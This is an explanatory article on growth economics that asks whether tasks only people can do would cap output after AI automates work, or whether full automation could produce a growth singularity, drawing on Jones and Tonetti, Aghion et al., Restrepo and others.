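# Can a labour bottleneck prevent a growth singularity after full automation?

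## What a labour bottleneck and a growth singularity are

Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how far AI can speed up economic growth. Some argue that output will stay limited by whatever work still needs a person, however good machines become at everything else. Others argue that machines able to do all the work would remove that limit, and that each round of growth would then make the next one faster.

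A labour bottleneck is a limit on output that comes from tasks only people perform, however productive machines become at other tasks. Full automation means that machines can do every task in production and research at no more than the cost of a person, and that firms use them to do so. A growth singularity occurs when output in a model becomes infinite at a finite date. In reality, growth would accelerate until some limit outside the model stopped it.

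Explosive growth is a weaker idea than a growth singularity. It means sustained growth at about ten times the recent rate, or roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more, though usage varies. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) sets the threshold at 30 percent a year for the whole world, while *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues 2026) uses the term for any growth whose rate keeps rising.

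*The Great Inflection?*, a spring 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu, illustrates how far apart informed people are. Besiroglu saw a 65 percent chance of tenfold growth lasting at least a decade once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks, while Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20 percent. Clancy accepted Besiroglu's account of the standard growth models and agreed that such AI would transform the economy. They differed mainly over how quickly automation would advance and whether the remaining tasks would matter.

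### Output, its inputs, and the odd one out

Output is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Growth theory explains it with three inputs. Capital is machinery, tools and buildings, including the computers that run AI. Labour is the work people do. Ideas are the stock of designs, methods and scientific knowledge. Nobody can count ideas, so economists usually infer their contribution from total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that more capital and labour do not explain.

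The income from production goes to workers and the owners of capital. The workers' fraction is called the labour share, and the owners' fraction is called the capital share. In American business outside farming, the labour share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960, according to a chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Workers still receive more than half the income, but in most models of full automation their share falls towards zero.

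Labour differs from the other inputs because higher output no longer increases its supply. When output rises, firms reinvest part of it in machines, and a richer economy can also pay for more research, which produces more ideas. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Labour was accumulable for most of history, because more output meant more food, and more food meant a larger population. This stopped being true in the developed countries around 1880. Fertility fell while incomes rose, a change that historians call the demographic transition, and since then extra output has made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Even a society that wanted to turn its wealth into workers could not do so quickly because, as Besiroglu points out in the debate with Clancy, human biology limits population growth to a few percent a year.

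This matters because many people can use the same idea at once, a property that the economist Paul Romer made central to growth theory. If a country could copy every factory and every worker, its output would double. It would not need a second stock of ideas, because the new factories could use the same solar panel designs as the old ones. If the larger country also came up with better designs, every factory would become more productive, and output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

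While population grew with output, increasing returns could make growth accelerate. Once population stopped responding to output, Davidson argues, capital and ideas alone were too weak to keep growth accelerating. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at about 2 percent a year since 1900. If machines could replace workers in both production and research, AI systems could play the role that population once did. More ideas would raise output, higher output would fund more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. The case for a singularity rests mainly on this feedback loop, which depends on how completely machines can replace labour.

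### Pairs of shoes and brands of shoe

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using about 5 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. If they use about 20 percent more, it is 2.

A left shoe is no use without a right one, so the elasticity of substitution between them is zero. A shop with a thousand left shoes and ten right shoes has ten pairs to sell, and another thousand left shoes would not give it any more pairs. At the other extreme, the elasticity between two brands of the same shoe is infinite, so if one brand runs out, customers buy the other.

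When the elasticity of substitution is below one, a shortage of either input limits output, and the scarce input's share of income grows as the other input accumulates. (In the shop, left shoes become almost worthless, and the maker of right shoes can charge nearly the full price of a pair.) When it is above one, increasing the plentiful input alone can keep raising output, and the scarce input's share shrinks. When it is exactly one, the shares stay constant.

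*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) relies on evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is not above one today. Capital accumulates with output but labour does not, so labour is the scarce input, and growth has depended on technology that makes each worker more productive. This is good evidence for a labour bottleneck in the present economy. It is weaker evidence about an automated economy, because the estimate describes machines that mostly need people to run them, and a machine that could do everything a worker does could take the worker's place.

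Even after full automation, tasks need not become interchangeable. A factory that makes left and right shoes by machine still has to make them in pairs, but its owner can build more machines for whichever shoe is short instead of waiting for a human shoemaker. Full automation removes the scarcity of human labour, but it doesn't remove the need for each task. A task that production cannot do without is a weak link, and it can hold output down for reasons unrelated to human labour. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", which can describe a machine's task as well as a person's.

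### Three kinds of growth path

The simplest path is exponential growth, in which output rises by the same percentage every year. At 2 percent a year, output doubles in 35 years. At 10 percent it doubles in a little over seven years, at 30 percent in about two years and eight months, and at 100 percent in one year. According to Clancy, a decade of growth at 20 percent would bring about as much progress as 90 years at the twentieth century's pace. None of these rates is a singularity, because even an economy that doubled every year forever would have finite output on every date.

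A singularity needs the growth rate itself to rise, and to rise fast enough. One equation separates most of the cases:

dy/dt = y^(1−b)

Here y is output, which starts at 1, and dy/dt is how fast it increases. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, y^(−b), so b determines how the growth rate changes as output rises. If b is above zero, the growth rate falls, and output still rises without limit but takes longer to double each time. If b is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is below zero, the rate rises with output, and the solution, y = (1 + bt)^(1/b), becomes infinite at time −1/b, which is time 2 when b is −0.5.

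The growth rate can also rise for ever while output remains finite at every date, a case between exponential growth and a singularity. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a "Type I" growth explosion, and call infinite output in finite time "Type II". The equation above cannot produce Type I, because output becomes infinite at a finite date if b is even slightly below zero. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is an artefact of using a power of y. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of output, growth keeps speeding up but output stays finite at every date. The table compares such a path (with a growth rate of 1 plus the natural logarithm of y) with three solutions of the equation.

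| Time | Growth rate falls (b = 0.5) | Growth rate constant (b = 0) | Growth rate rises, output always finite | Output infinite at time 2 (b = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 33 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 295 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 553 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 20 | about 194 million | no value |

At time 1.5, the path with no singularity is well ahead of the path with one. An observer who saw only the early rows could not easily tell which was which. Ord gives a similar warning about AI progress. If a measure of capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity if the same pattern continued.

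The equation also doesn't specify how many years one unit of time lasts, so a model with a singularity can still describe decades of fairly ordinary growth. If an economy starts at 2 percent growth a year and follows the last column, one unit of time is 50 years and the singularity arrives after a century. The growth rate passes 10 percent only in year 80, 30 percent in year 93 and 100 percent in year 98.

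### Good's argument, and what it leaves out

The best-known argument for a runaway process, from the British mathematician I. J. Good, is about intelligence rather than output. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, one with that of "the baby Newton". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive development in science" would follow. Good explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than anything that had happened before in any science, which is still finite. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

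Three years later, Good (1965) gave the argument the form that people still quote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good expected such machines to design all the later ones.

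The argument establishes that there is a feedback loop but not how strong it is, and the gains from a loop can also shrink toward zero. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, the successor designs one that is 5 percent better, the next gain is 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but the improvements add up to only about 21 percent over the first machine. If each generation is instead 10 percent better than the last and takes the same time to build, growth is exponential.

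A process that moves in steps like these can reach a singularity only if the steps also become shorter. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In this model, AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This assumes that each doubling takes no more research than the one before, although real improvements in chips have needed more and more labour and capital. It also assumes that no step, such as building a factory or training a model, has a minimum duration. Ord proves that if the time around the loop cannot fall below some minimum, there will be no singularity, however fast output per loop grows.

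The same holds for the economy as a whole. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, automated research creates two feedback loops, one through better technology and one through extra output, which funds more research. Growth keeps accelerating only if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns to research, where each advance tends to take more effort than the last.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects output to become infinite, and compares the infinity to a singularity in physics, where a theory stops applying because something it left out becomes important. In a growth model, the missing factor might be a shortage of energy or materials, or a production step that can't be sped up. The model may still be useful up to that point. Exponential growth describes the early spread of many things that later level off, and a path towards a singularity could likewise fit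 the facts while output rises by several orders of magnitude. But the model could also fail early. Clancy worries that growth models rest on simplifications that are harmless under ordinary conditions, and that nobody knows which of them would still be harmless at 20 percent growth a year.

Whether AI will cause a singularity depends on three separate questions: whether automation becomes complete or leaves some tasks to people, whether complete automation would make growth accelerate without limit, and how fast all this would happen. In an earlier version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek found standard models in which AI lowers the growth rate, raises it once and permanently, makes it rise forever, or drives output to infinity. Full automation could raise growth once to a higher, steady rate, much as the Industrial Revolution did. Growth could also accelerate, but over a century.

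## How the tasks people still do limit growth

As long as people must do some of the work, better machines bring smaller and smaller gains. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 draft) is the most detailed recent attempt to measure this limit. It treats the economy as a list of tasks, estimates how much past growth came from moving tasks to machines, and draws lessons for AI.

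### An economy as a list of tasks

In the model, production needs every task on a fixed list, and either people or machines can do each one. Tilling a field is one such task, whether a farmer uses a hoe, an ox and plough or a satellite-guided tractor. The amount done of any task is

task output = (machine productivity × machines) + (worker productivity × workers)

with different productivities for different tasks. Since the two parts simply add up, machines and workers are perfect substitutes within a task, and firms use whichever costs less. Firms automate a task when machines become the cheaper option.

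The tasks themselves are poor substitutes for one another. Total output, Y, depends on the output of each task (Y₁, Y₂ and so on) and on s, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is below one. Leaving out some weights, the relation is

Y^((s−1)/s) = Y₁^((s−1)/s) + Y₂^((s−1)/s) + …

When s is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and the equation becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … Suppose an economy has only two tasks, calculation and nursing, and does 2 units of each. Then 1/Y is 1/2 + 1/2, so output is 1. If computers raise calculation tenfold, output rises to 1.82. Another tenfold increase raises it only to 1.98. Even infinite calculation would raise output only to 2, because there would still be only 2 units of nursing.

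The same thing happens inside a single job. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but an economist still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

### Baumol's cost disease

Cheaper calculation also changes what people spend money on. In the two-task economy, calculation starts with half of all spending. Its share falls to 9 percent after the first tenfold increase and to 1 percent after the second. The price of calculation falls faster than its use grows, so nearly all spending goes to nursing, even though nurses are no more productive than before.

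Industries that improve quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly, including many services, take up more of it. Growth in the whole economy then increasingly depends on the industries that improve least. William Baumol described this pattern in 1967, and economists now call it Baumol's cost disease.

Aghion and colleagues derived Baumol's cost disease from a simpler task model, in which two things change the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. When firms automate new tasks, that share rises. When machines get more productive at tasks they already do, the price of their output falls and the share shrinks. These two effects can balance. In one of their examples, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Output grows at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two thirds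 of all income even as the fraction of tasks they do falls towards zero.

Computers themselves fit the pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, according to Jones and Tonetti. Yet the share of American private-business income that goes to computers and related equipment rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing became so cheap that firms spent a smaller part of their income on far more of it. (The figures come from data published in 2024, so they miss much of the recent spending on AI data centres.)

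### What infinite productivity would add

The task equation also shows how much an economy could gain by perfecting some of its tasks. If markets are competitive, each task's term on the right-hand side, as a fraction of the total, equals that task's share of all costs. Let c be the cost share of the tasks that AI makes infinitely productive. Their output goes to infinity, and because the exponent is negative, their terms go to zero. If nothing else changes, the right-hand side shrinks to 1−c of its old value. Solving for output gives

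new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−c))^(s/(1−s))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, and to cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer. About two thirds of income goes to labour, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so c is one third. They also consider a future in which machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks. The remaining 5 percent might include comforting a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring a renovated building. The table shows how many times larger output would become in each case.

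| Tasks made infinitely productive | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (c = 2 percent) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (c = one third) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95 percent of tasks (c = 95 percent) | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for s. At that value, infinite productivity at everything people do on computers would make the economy only 19 percent larger, equal to about nine years of growth at 2 percent. (They print this gain as 1.18, but the formula gives 1.19.) Infinite productivity at 95 percent of tasks would make the economy 3.6 times as large, equal to about 65 years of growth at the same rate.

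A finite improvement can bring output close to the cap, because the other tasks soon hold it back. At s = 0.3, a tenfold improvement in the same 95 percent of tasks would already make output 3.5 times larger. The elasticity matters much more than the size of the improvement, as the bottom row of the table shows. The gain also grows without limit as c approaches 100 percent, so output is capped only while some tasks remain unimproved.

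Weak links can do more harm when they fail than good when they improve. Neely (2026) reports in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* that, in Jones and Tonetti's model, a tenfold improvement in tasks worth 1 percent of output adds less than 1 percent to total output, while a tenfold deterioration in the same tasks cuts it by 68 percent. The task equation gives that loss when s is 0.2, and 39 percent when s is 0.3. An economy that automated quickly but unreliably could therefore lose a good part of its gains if a few tasks failed.

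The formula also holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so it leaves out what people who used to do the perfected tasks could add by moving to the remaining ones. This effect can be large. In the two-task economy, suppose that calculation and nursing employ equal numbers of equally able people. Infinite calculation alone doubles output, but if everyone who used to calculate becomes a nurse, nursing doubles too and total output quadruples.

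For cognitive work at s = 0.3, the gain rises from 19 to about 48 percent if all the displaced workers move to the remaining human tasks and do them as well as the people already there. In the 95 percent case, moving every released worker and machine into the last 5 percent of tasks would multiply output by 72 instead of 3.6. These are upper bounds because displaced workers may lack the skills for the remaining tasks. Most accountants, for example, would not be good electricians, at least at first. But some of this movement would happen, and Jones and Tonetti's full model includes it. In that model, automation raises labour productivity because the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks.

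### What automation contributed after 1950

The formula describes a hypothetical future, but the same model can be fitted to the past. Jones and Tonetti start from the observation that a firm switches a task to machines at the point where machines and people cost the same. The switch itself therefore saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while a person doing the same task hardly would. This leads to their central equation:

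TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

Baseline growth includes people getting better at their tasks and any other source of productivity, such as better products. In American private business, total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, and the capital share averaged 35 percent. To divide that productivity growth between the two terms, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly tasks had moved from people to machines.

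They had no ready-made figures for this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, including only tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked it to estimate how far firms had automated each task at various dates, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year, firms automated about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

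The calculation also needs the assumption that firms tend to automate tasks that take a lot of labour. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution prepared people for walking and seeing but not for solving complex equations, so people need a lot of labour to do the tasks where machines have an advantage.

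If s is 0.3, automation at this pace accounts for all the measured growth in labour productivity, and baseline growth is at most −0.1 percent a year. Nearly all TFP growth must then come from the second term, which implies that machines improved at individual tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. The gap is at least 3 points in each of the five industries studied separately, which range from farming to software.

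Jones and Tonetti then imagined that firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had automated no new tasks. What the machines made would have become so cheap that the capital share fell almost to zero, whereas it actually rose to 42 percent. Further improvements to the machines would then have had almost no effect on productivity, and at least 87 percent of the TFP growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1987, carmakers would have lost 57 percent of their later productivity growth, and computer manufacturers 20 percent.

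This is a strong case for weak links, but it can also support the view that AI will speed up growth. If most past growth came from extending machines to new tasks, and AI does this much faster, the same accounting implies faster growth.

The exact figures are less reliable. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software it turns negative. In a January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The figures also depend on s. With s at 0.5, as in their January slides, freezing automation removes 134 percent of TFP growth, meaning productivity would have fallen. With s at 0.1, it removes 57 percent. Jones and Tonetti warned in the March draft that its numbers may change, and they released a new version in November 2026.

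Another weakness of the thought experiment, which they acknowledge, is that it assumes machines would have improved just as fast with no new tasks to do, although engineers would presumably have worked on other things. The broad finding that new uses for machines mattered a great deal holds at every elasticity they tried but still depends on ChatGPT's automation rate.

### How far past elasticities apply to AI

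Much depends on s, but economists have rarely measured substitution between tasks directly. They have mostly measured substitution between capital and labour, and Jones and Tonetti rely on three such estimates, all below one. Gechert and colleagues (2022) combined many published studies and argued for an average of 0.3. Young (2025) used American industry data and found about 0.4 to 0.5. Oberfield and Raval (2021) found 0.5 to 0.7.

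Jones and Tonetti treat measured elasticities as upper limits on s. When machines become cheaper, a firm can use more of them on tasks they already do and can also give them tasks that people used to do. The measured elasticity reflects both responses, but s reflects only the first, so s should be lower. How much lower is hard to say, and Jones and Tonetti have reduced the value they use. It was 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March, and by July the paper used 0.2, according to a blog post that month, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). In the 95 percent case, lowering s from 0.5 to 0.2 reduces the gain from twentyfold to about twofold.

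These estimates may not apply to advanced AI. They describe machines that mostly needed people to run them. They also come from fairly modest changes in wages and prices, but the formula applies them to tasks that have become infinitely productive.

Barnett (2025) looked for evidence more relevant to AI in the shift to remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to *Comment on Barnett 2025*, Barnett found that about 34 percent of tasks could be done remotely, and considered the effect of AI multiplying the remote workforce by a thousand. Output would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 3 if the elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person tasks were 0.5, and by a factor of 300 if it were 10. The pandemic is weak evidence for the higher elasticity, because a meeting held by video is the same task done in a different place. Its success doesn't show that more remote work can make up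 for less in-person work, such as nursing.

When a machine can replace a whole worker, the elasticity of substitution between people and machines within a task becomes important. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people and machines are already perfect substitutes within any task that both can do, however low s is. Bayesian Investor therefore argues that s stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and disagrees with Jones mainly about how soon general-purpose robots will arrive. The argument is right about the labour bottleneck, but s can still matter because a task done by machines can also be a weak link.

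Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise doubts that numbers fitted to the past forty years or more will still hold after recent progress in AI. Coey suggests adding to the model "digital workers", whose number would grow with investment and make up for the slow growth of human labour. Coey also notes that people and machines might do the bottleneck tasks together. Better machines would then make people more productive at the work that limits output, which cannot happen in a model that assigns each task to either people or machines.

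Neither argument is a reason to think that s is high, but past estimates of s are weak evidence of how many essential tasks AI will leave to people, or for how long.

### A large gain in a short time

Even if some tasks always need people, growth can be very fast for years while firms automate the rest, though it must eventually slow. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count this among their three main arguments for explosive growth, but accept that such a surge might be temporary.

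A one-off gain spread over several years raises the growth rate in each of those years. If the gain makes output G times as large over T years, the extra growth is G^(1/T) − 1 a year. The next table applies this to gains from the weak-link formula, on top of baseline growth of 2 percent.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | One-off gain | Annual growth if it takes 10 years | Annual growth if it takes 30 years |
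|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work, s = 0.3 | 1.19 times | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Cognitive work, s = 0.5 | 1.5 times | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| Cognitive work, s = 0.75 | 3.4 times | 15% | 6.2% |
| 95 percent of tasks, s = 0.3 | 3.6 times | 16% | 6.5% |
| 95 percent of tasks, s = 0.5 | 20 times | 38% | 13% |

Jones and Tonetti do a version of this calculation in their January slides. They divide the 50 percent gain from cognitive work by ten years and get about 5 extra percentage points of growth a year (4.1 with compounding). They describe this as a one-time effect on the level of output, which is correct, but a one-time effect that tripled output within a decade would still mean faster growth than any large economy has seen.

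Reaching the threshold for explosive growth is harder, because averaging 20 percent a year for ten years requires a one-off gain of about fivefold. At s = 0.3, if nobody changed jobs, AI would have to perfect the tasks that make up almost 98 percent of all costs. If every released worker and machine moved into the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, 68 percent would be enough. The true requirement probably lies between these figures, and it depends heavily on how quickly people can retrain.

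*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* studies the growth surge using a modified version of a model that Davidson built in 2023. In Davidson's model, AI can do more tasks as developers use more computing power to train it, until it can do everything. The modified version permanently stops automation before that point, on the grounds that customers prefer people in some jobs and laws protect others. For example, several state bar associations threatened the start-up DoNotPay with criminal charges when it planned to have AI feed instructions to someone arguing a case in court.

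If automation is capped at 20 percent of tasks, growth in world output never exceeds 6 percent a year. With a cap of 40 percent, growth peaks at 12 percent and stays above 10 percent for about five years. With a cap of 60 percent, it peaks at 23 percent and stays above 10 percent for about ten years. The peak is 44 percent with a cap of 80 percent. With a cap of 95 percent, growth peaks at 71 percent and stays above 10 percent from 2037 to 2084.

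The 95 percent result cannot come from the weak-link formula alone. Growth of at least 10 percent a year for 47 years multiplies output by at least 88, while the formula gives a factor of 3.6 at s = 0.3 and 20 at s = 0.5. The rest must come from changes the formula holds fixed or rules out, such as workers moving into the remaining tasks, new technology that improves those tasks too, or easier substitution between tasks. The argument for a long surge is weaker than the argument for a short one because it requires much more than quick automation.

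Even the short surge depends on firms adopting AI across most of the economy within about a decade. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively but its effects on output to arrive with long delays. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline. That baseline falls between the first two rows of the table, where AI perfects all cognitive work in ten years and people still do the physical work.

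If some human tasks remained permanently, growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti set this rate at about 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by judgement to fit their finding that people improve slowly. After a decade of growth at 16 percent, the economy could therefore end up growing more slowly than it does today, although it would be far richer.

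## What changes when machines can do every task

In the two-task economy of calculation and nursing, infinitely fast computers can at most double output if nobody changes jobs, because only people can nurse. Full automation removes this limit, even if calculation is still a poor substitute for nursing.

### Machines for both tasks

Suppose the economy has K machines, each able to do one unit of either task, and half work on each task. The task equation becomes 1/Y = 2/K + 2/K, so output is K/4. Both tasks are still weak links, but as in the automated shoe factory, owners can build more machines for whichever task is short. Doubling the number of machines doubles the amount of each task done, and so doubles output, however many machines there already are.

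Machines may be much worse at nursing than at calculation. If a machine can do only a tenth of a unit of nursing, output falls to about K/17, even with the best allocation, which puts about three quarters of the machines into nursing. Output still doubles whenever the number of machines doubles. If calculation then became infinitely productive, almost all the machines could move to nursing, but output would rise only to K/10. After full automation, weak links still limit output per machine, but they no longer cap total output.

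Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, proves this for a wide range of production functions. The proof assumes that some finite amount of computing power can do any job a person does. (For physical work, "computing power" includes the energy that machines need to act on the world.) A worker who does the job then saves the economy that much computing power, so workers and computers can share one unit of measurement:

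output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace the workers)

Here A is a constant. Before full automation, more computers are of little use without people to do the other tasks. Afterwards, computing power and human labour add together, and the human part becomes negligible as computing power grows.

It could take a while for output to become roughly proportional to computing power. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. On these figures, eight billion human brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all today's computers. Output would become roughly proportional to computing power only once computers had closed most of that gap, or software needed far fewer operations than a brain does.

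People could also keep some jobs without slowing growth. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and moving goods, from "supplementary" work, which might include crafts and hospitality. Output can grow without limit while the amount of supplementary work stays fixed. *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), likewise argues that machines need only master a set of tasks sufficient for unlimited growth. They question the assumption that doubling computers and workers doubles output, because production also uses materials, space and energy.

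### How fast an economy of machines grows

Once output is proportional to capital, its growth rate follows from simple bookkeeping. Savings pay for new machines, while some of the old ones wear out. Per unit of capital, this gives

growth rate = (saving rate × output per unit of capital) − depreciation rate

Economists call this AK growth, after the equation Y = AK, where A is output per unit of capital. Suppose 100 machines produce output worth 50 machines a year. If people save 40 percent of it, they can build 20 new machines. Five old ones wear out, so the stock grows to 115 and the economy grows by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 15 percent. The next year it grows by 15 percent again, because the extra machines are as productive as the first hundred. If output per unit of capital doubled, growth would rise to 0.4 × 1 − 0.05, or 35 percent.

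Saving can't sustain growth like this today, because each extra machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less than the one before. Full automation ends these diminishing returns, but it doesn't guarantee fast growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that investment is 20 percent of output, that 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and that the capital stock is worth two and a half years' output. With these figures the formula gives 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent, about as fast as their model economy grows at the start, before full automation. An automated economy with the same saving rate and the same output per unit of capital would therefore grow no faster, even though labour no longer held it back.

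Fast growth therefore requires machine workers that are cheap compared with what they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how cheap, in a model where technology never improves and investors divide their money between AI workers and ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI system that replaces one worker costs less than

$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

The threshold is about $15,000 at a saving rate of 20 percent and about $40,000 at 40 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the actual cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, using hardware prices at the time and an estimate of how much computing the brain does. This leaves little room for error. Their estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and excludes a robot body for physical work. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, growth in the same model would fall from 30 percent to about 6 percent, even before subtracting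 depreciation.

### Constant, improving and responsive technology

So far, output per unit of capital has stayed the same. Whether full automation leads to a singularity depends mostly on how it changes.

If technology is constant, growth is fast but steady. If technology improves at a constant rate, growth keeps accelerating, but output is still finite at every date. Trammell and Korinek describe the level of technology as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, so as technology improves, the machines might double in number one year and triple the next. A singularity becomes possible if technology improves faster as output grows.

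The table shows growth rates for the example above, with a saving rate of 40 percent and depreciation of 5 percent. Output per unit of capital starts at 0.5. In the third column it rises by 2 percent a year. In the last column it rises by about 0.1 percent for every 1 percent rise in output.

| Year | Constant technology | Technology improves 2% a year | Technology improves with output |
|---|---|---|---|
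| 0 | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| 20 | 15% | 27% | 29% |
| 40 | 15% | 42% | 82% |
| 50 | 15% | 51% | about 560% |
| 60 | 15% | 63% | no value |
| 100 | 15% | 145% | no value |

Output in the last column becomes infinite shortly before year 52. With steady improvement, technology takes 35 years to double, however rich the economy becomes. When technology responds to output, faster output growth speeds up technological improvement, which makes output grow faster still. Full automation of production can therefore cause a singularity only if growth also speeds up the improvement of technology.

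Automated research is the best-known way this could happen, but not the only one. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines improve by learning from data, and a larger economy produces more data. Each addition to the data helps less than the one before. But when output is roughly proportional to capital, output still becomes infinite at a finite date if technology keeps responding to output, even weakly.

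A weak response can take a very long time to matter, though. If technology improved by only 0.02 percent for each 1 percent rise in output, the singularity in the example would come after about 280 years. Technology could also stop improving. If output per unit of capital could never exceed 2, growth would level off at 0.4 × 2 − 0.05, or 75 percent a year.

Weak links, the inputs that improve slowest, make a ceiling on output per unit of capital plausible. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants improved only modestly and are limited by thermodynamics. If machines need both computation and electricity to build more machines, slow progress in generating electricity will hold down output per unit of capital.

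Some models rule out a singularity by assumption. Restrepo finds that AI scientists can sustain exponential growth but cannot cause a singularity. But Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so a richer economy cannot build computers any faster. Thompson and colleagues say later work should replace this assumption.

### Automating goods and automating ideas

Aghion and colleagues compared automating the production of goods with automating the production of ideas. In their first example, machines make all the goods and technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Growth accelerates forever, but output is finite at every date, as in the third column of the table.

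In the second example, people still make all the goods, but machines do all the research. Output equals the stock of ideas, A, times the number of workers, which is fixed. New ideas arrive according to

dA/dt = K × A^φ

The number φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Aghion and colleagues prove that if φ is above zero, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They first show that ideas must grow faster than capital. If the two grew at the same rate, the ratio of ideas to capital would be constant, so capital would grow at a steady rate while the growth of ideas accelerated, which is a contradiction. With depreciation set to zero and suitable units, the product of the two growth rates is A^φ. Since ideas have the higher rate, that rate must exceed the square root of the product, A^(φ/2). A quantity whose growth rate stays above a positive power of its own size becomes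 infinite at a finite date.

This singularity occurs in an economy where people make every product, but it does not show that a labour bottleneck in production is harmless, because the model assumes that new ideas make workers more productive at everything, without limit. If ideas could not improve some essential human task, that task would still cap output. The condition on φ is also hard to meet. Jones and Tonetti, drawing on measured research productivity, set φ at −2, which means that ideas become much harder to find as they accumulate.

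In the third example, a singularity occurs without full automation of either goods or research. This requires an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly one, so that no fixed amount of human work can cap output. If machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and φ is 0.5, a singularity follows when doubling the stock of ideas, with capital and labour unchanged, raises output by more than about 41 percent. If the elasticity is below one, as most of the evidence suggests, a singularity requires machines to do all the tasks.

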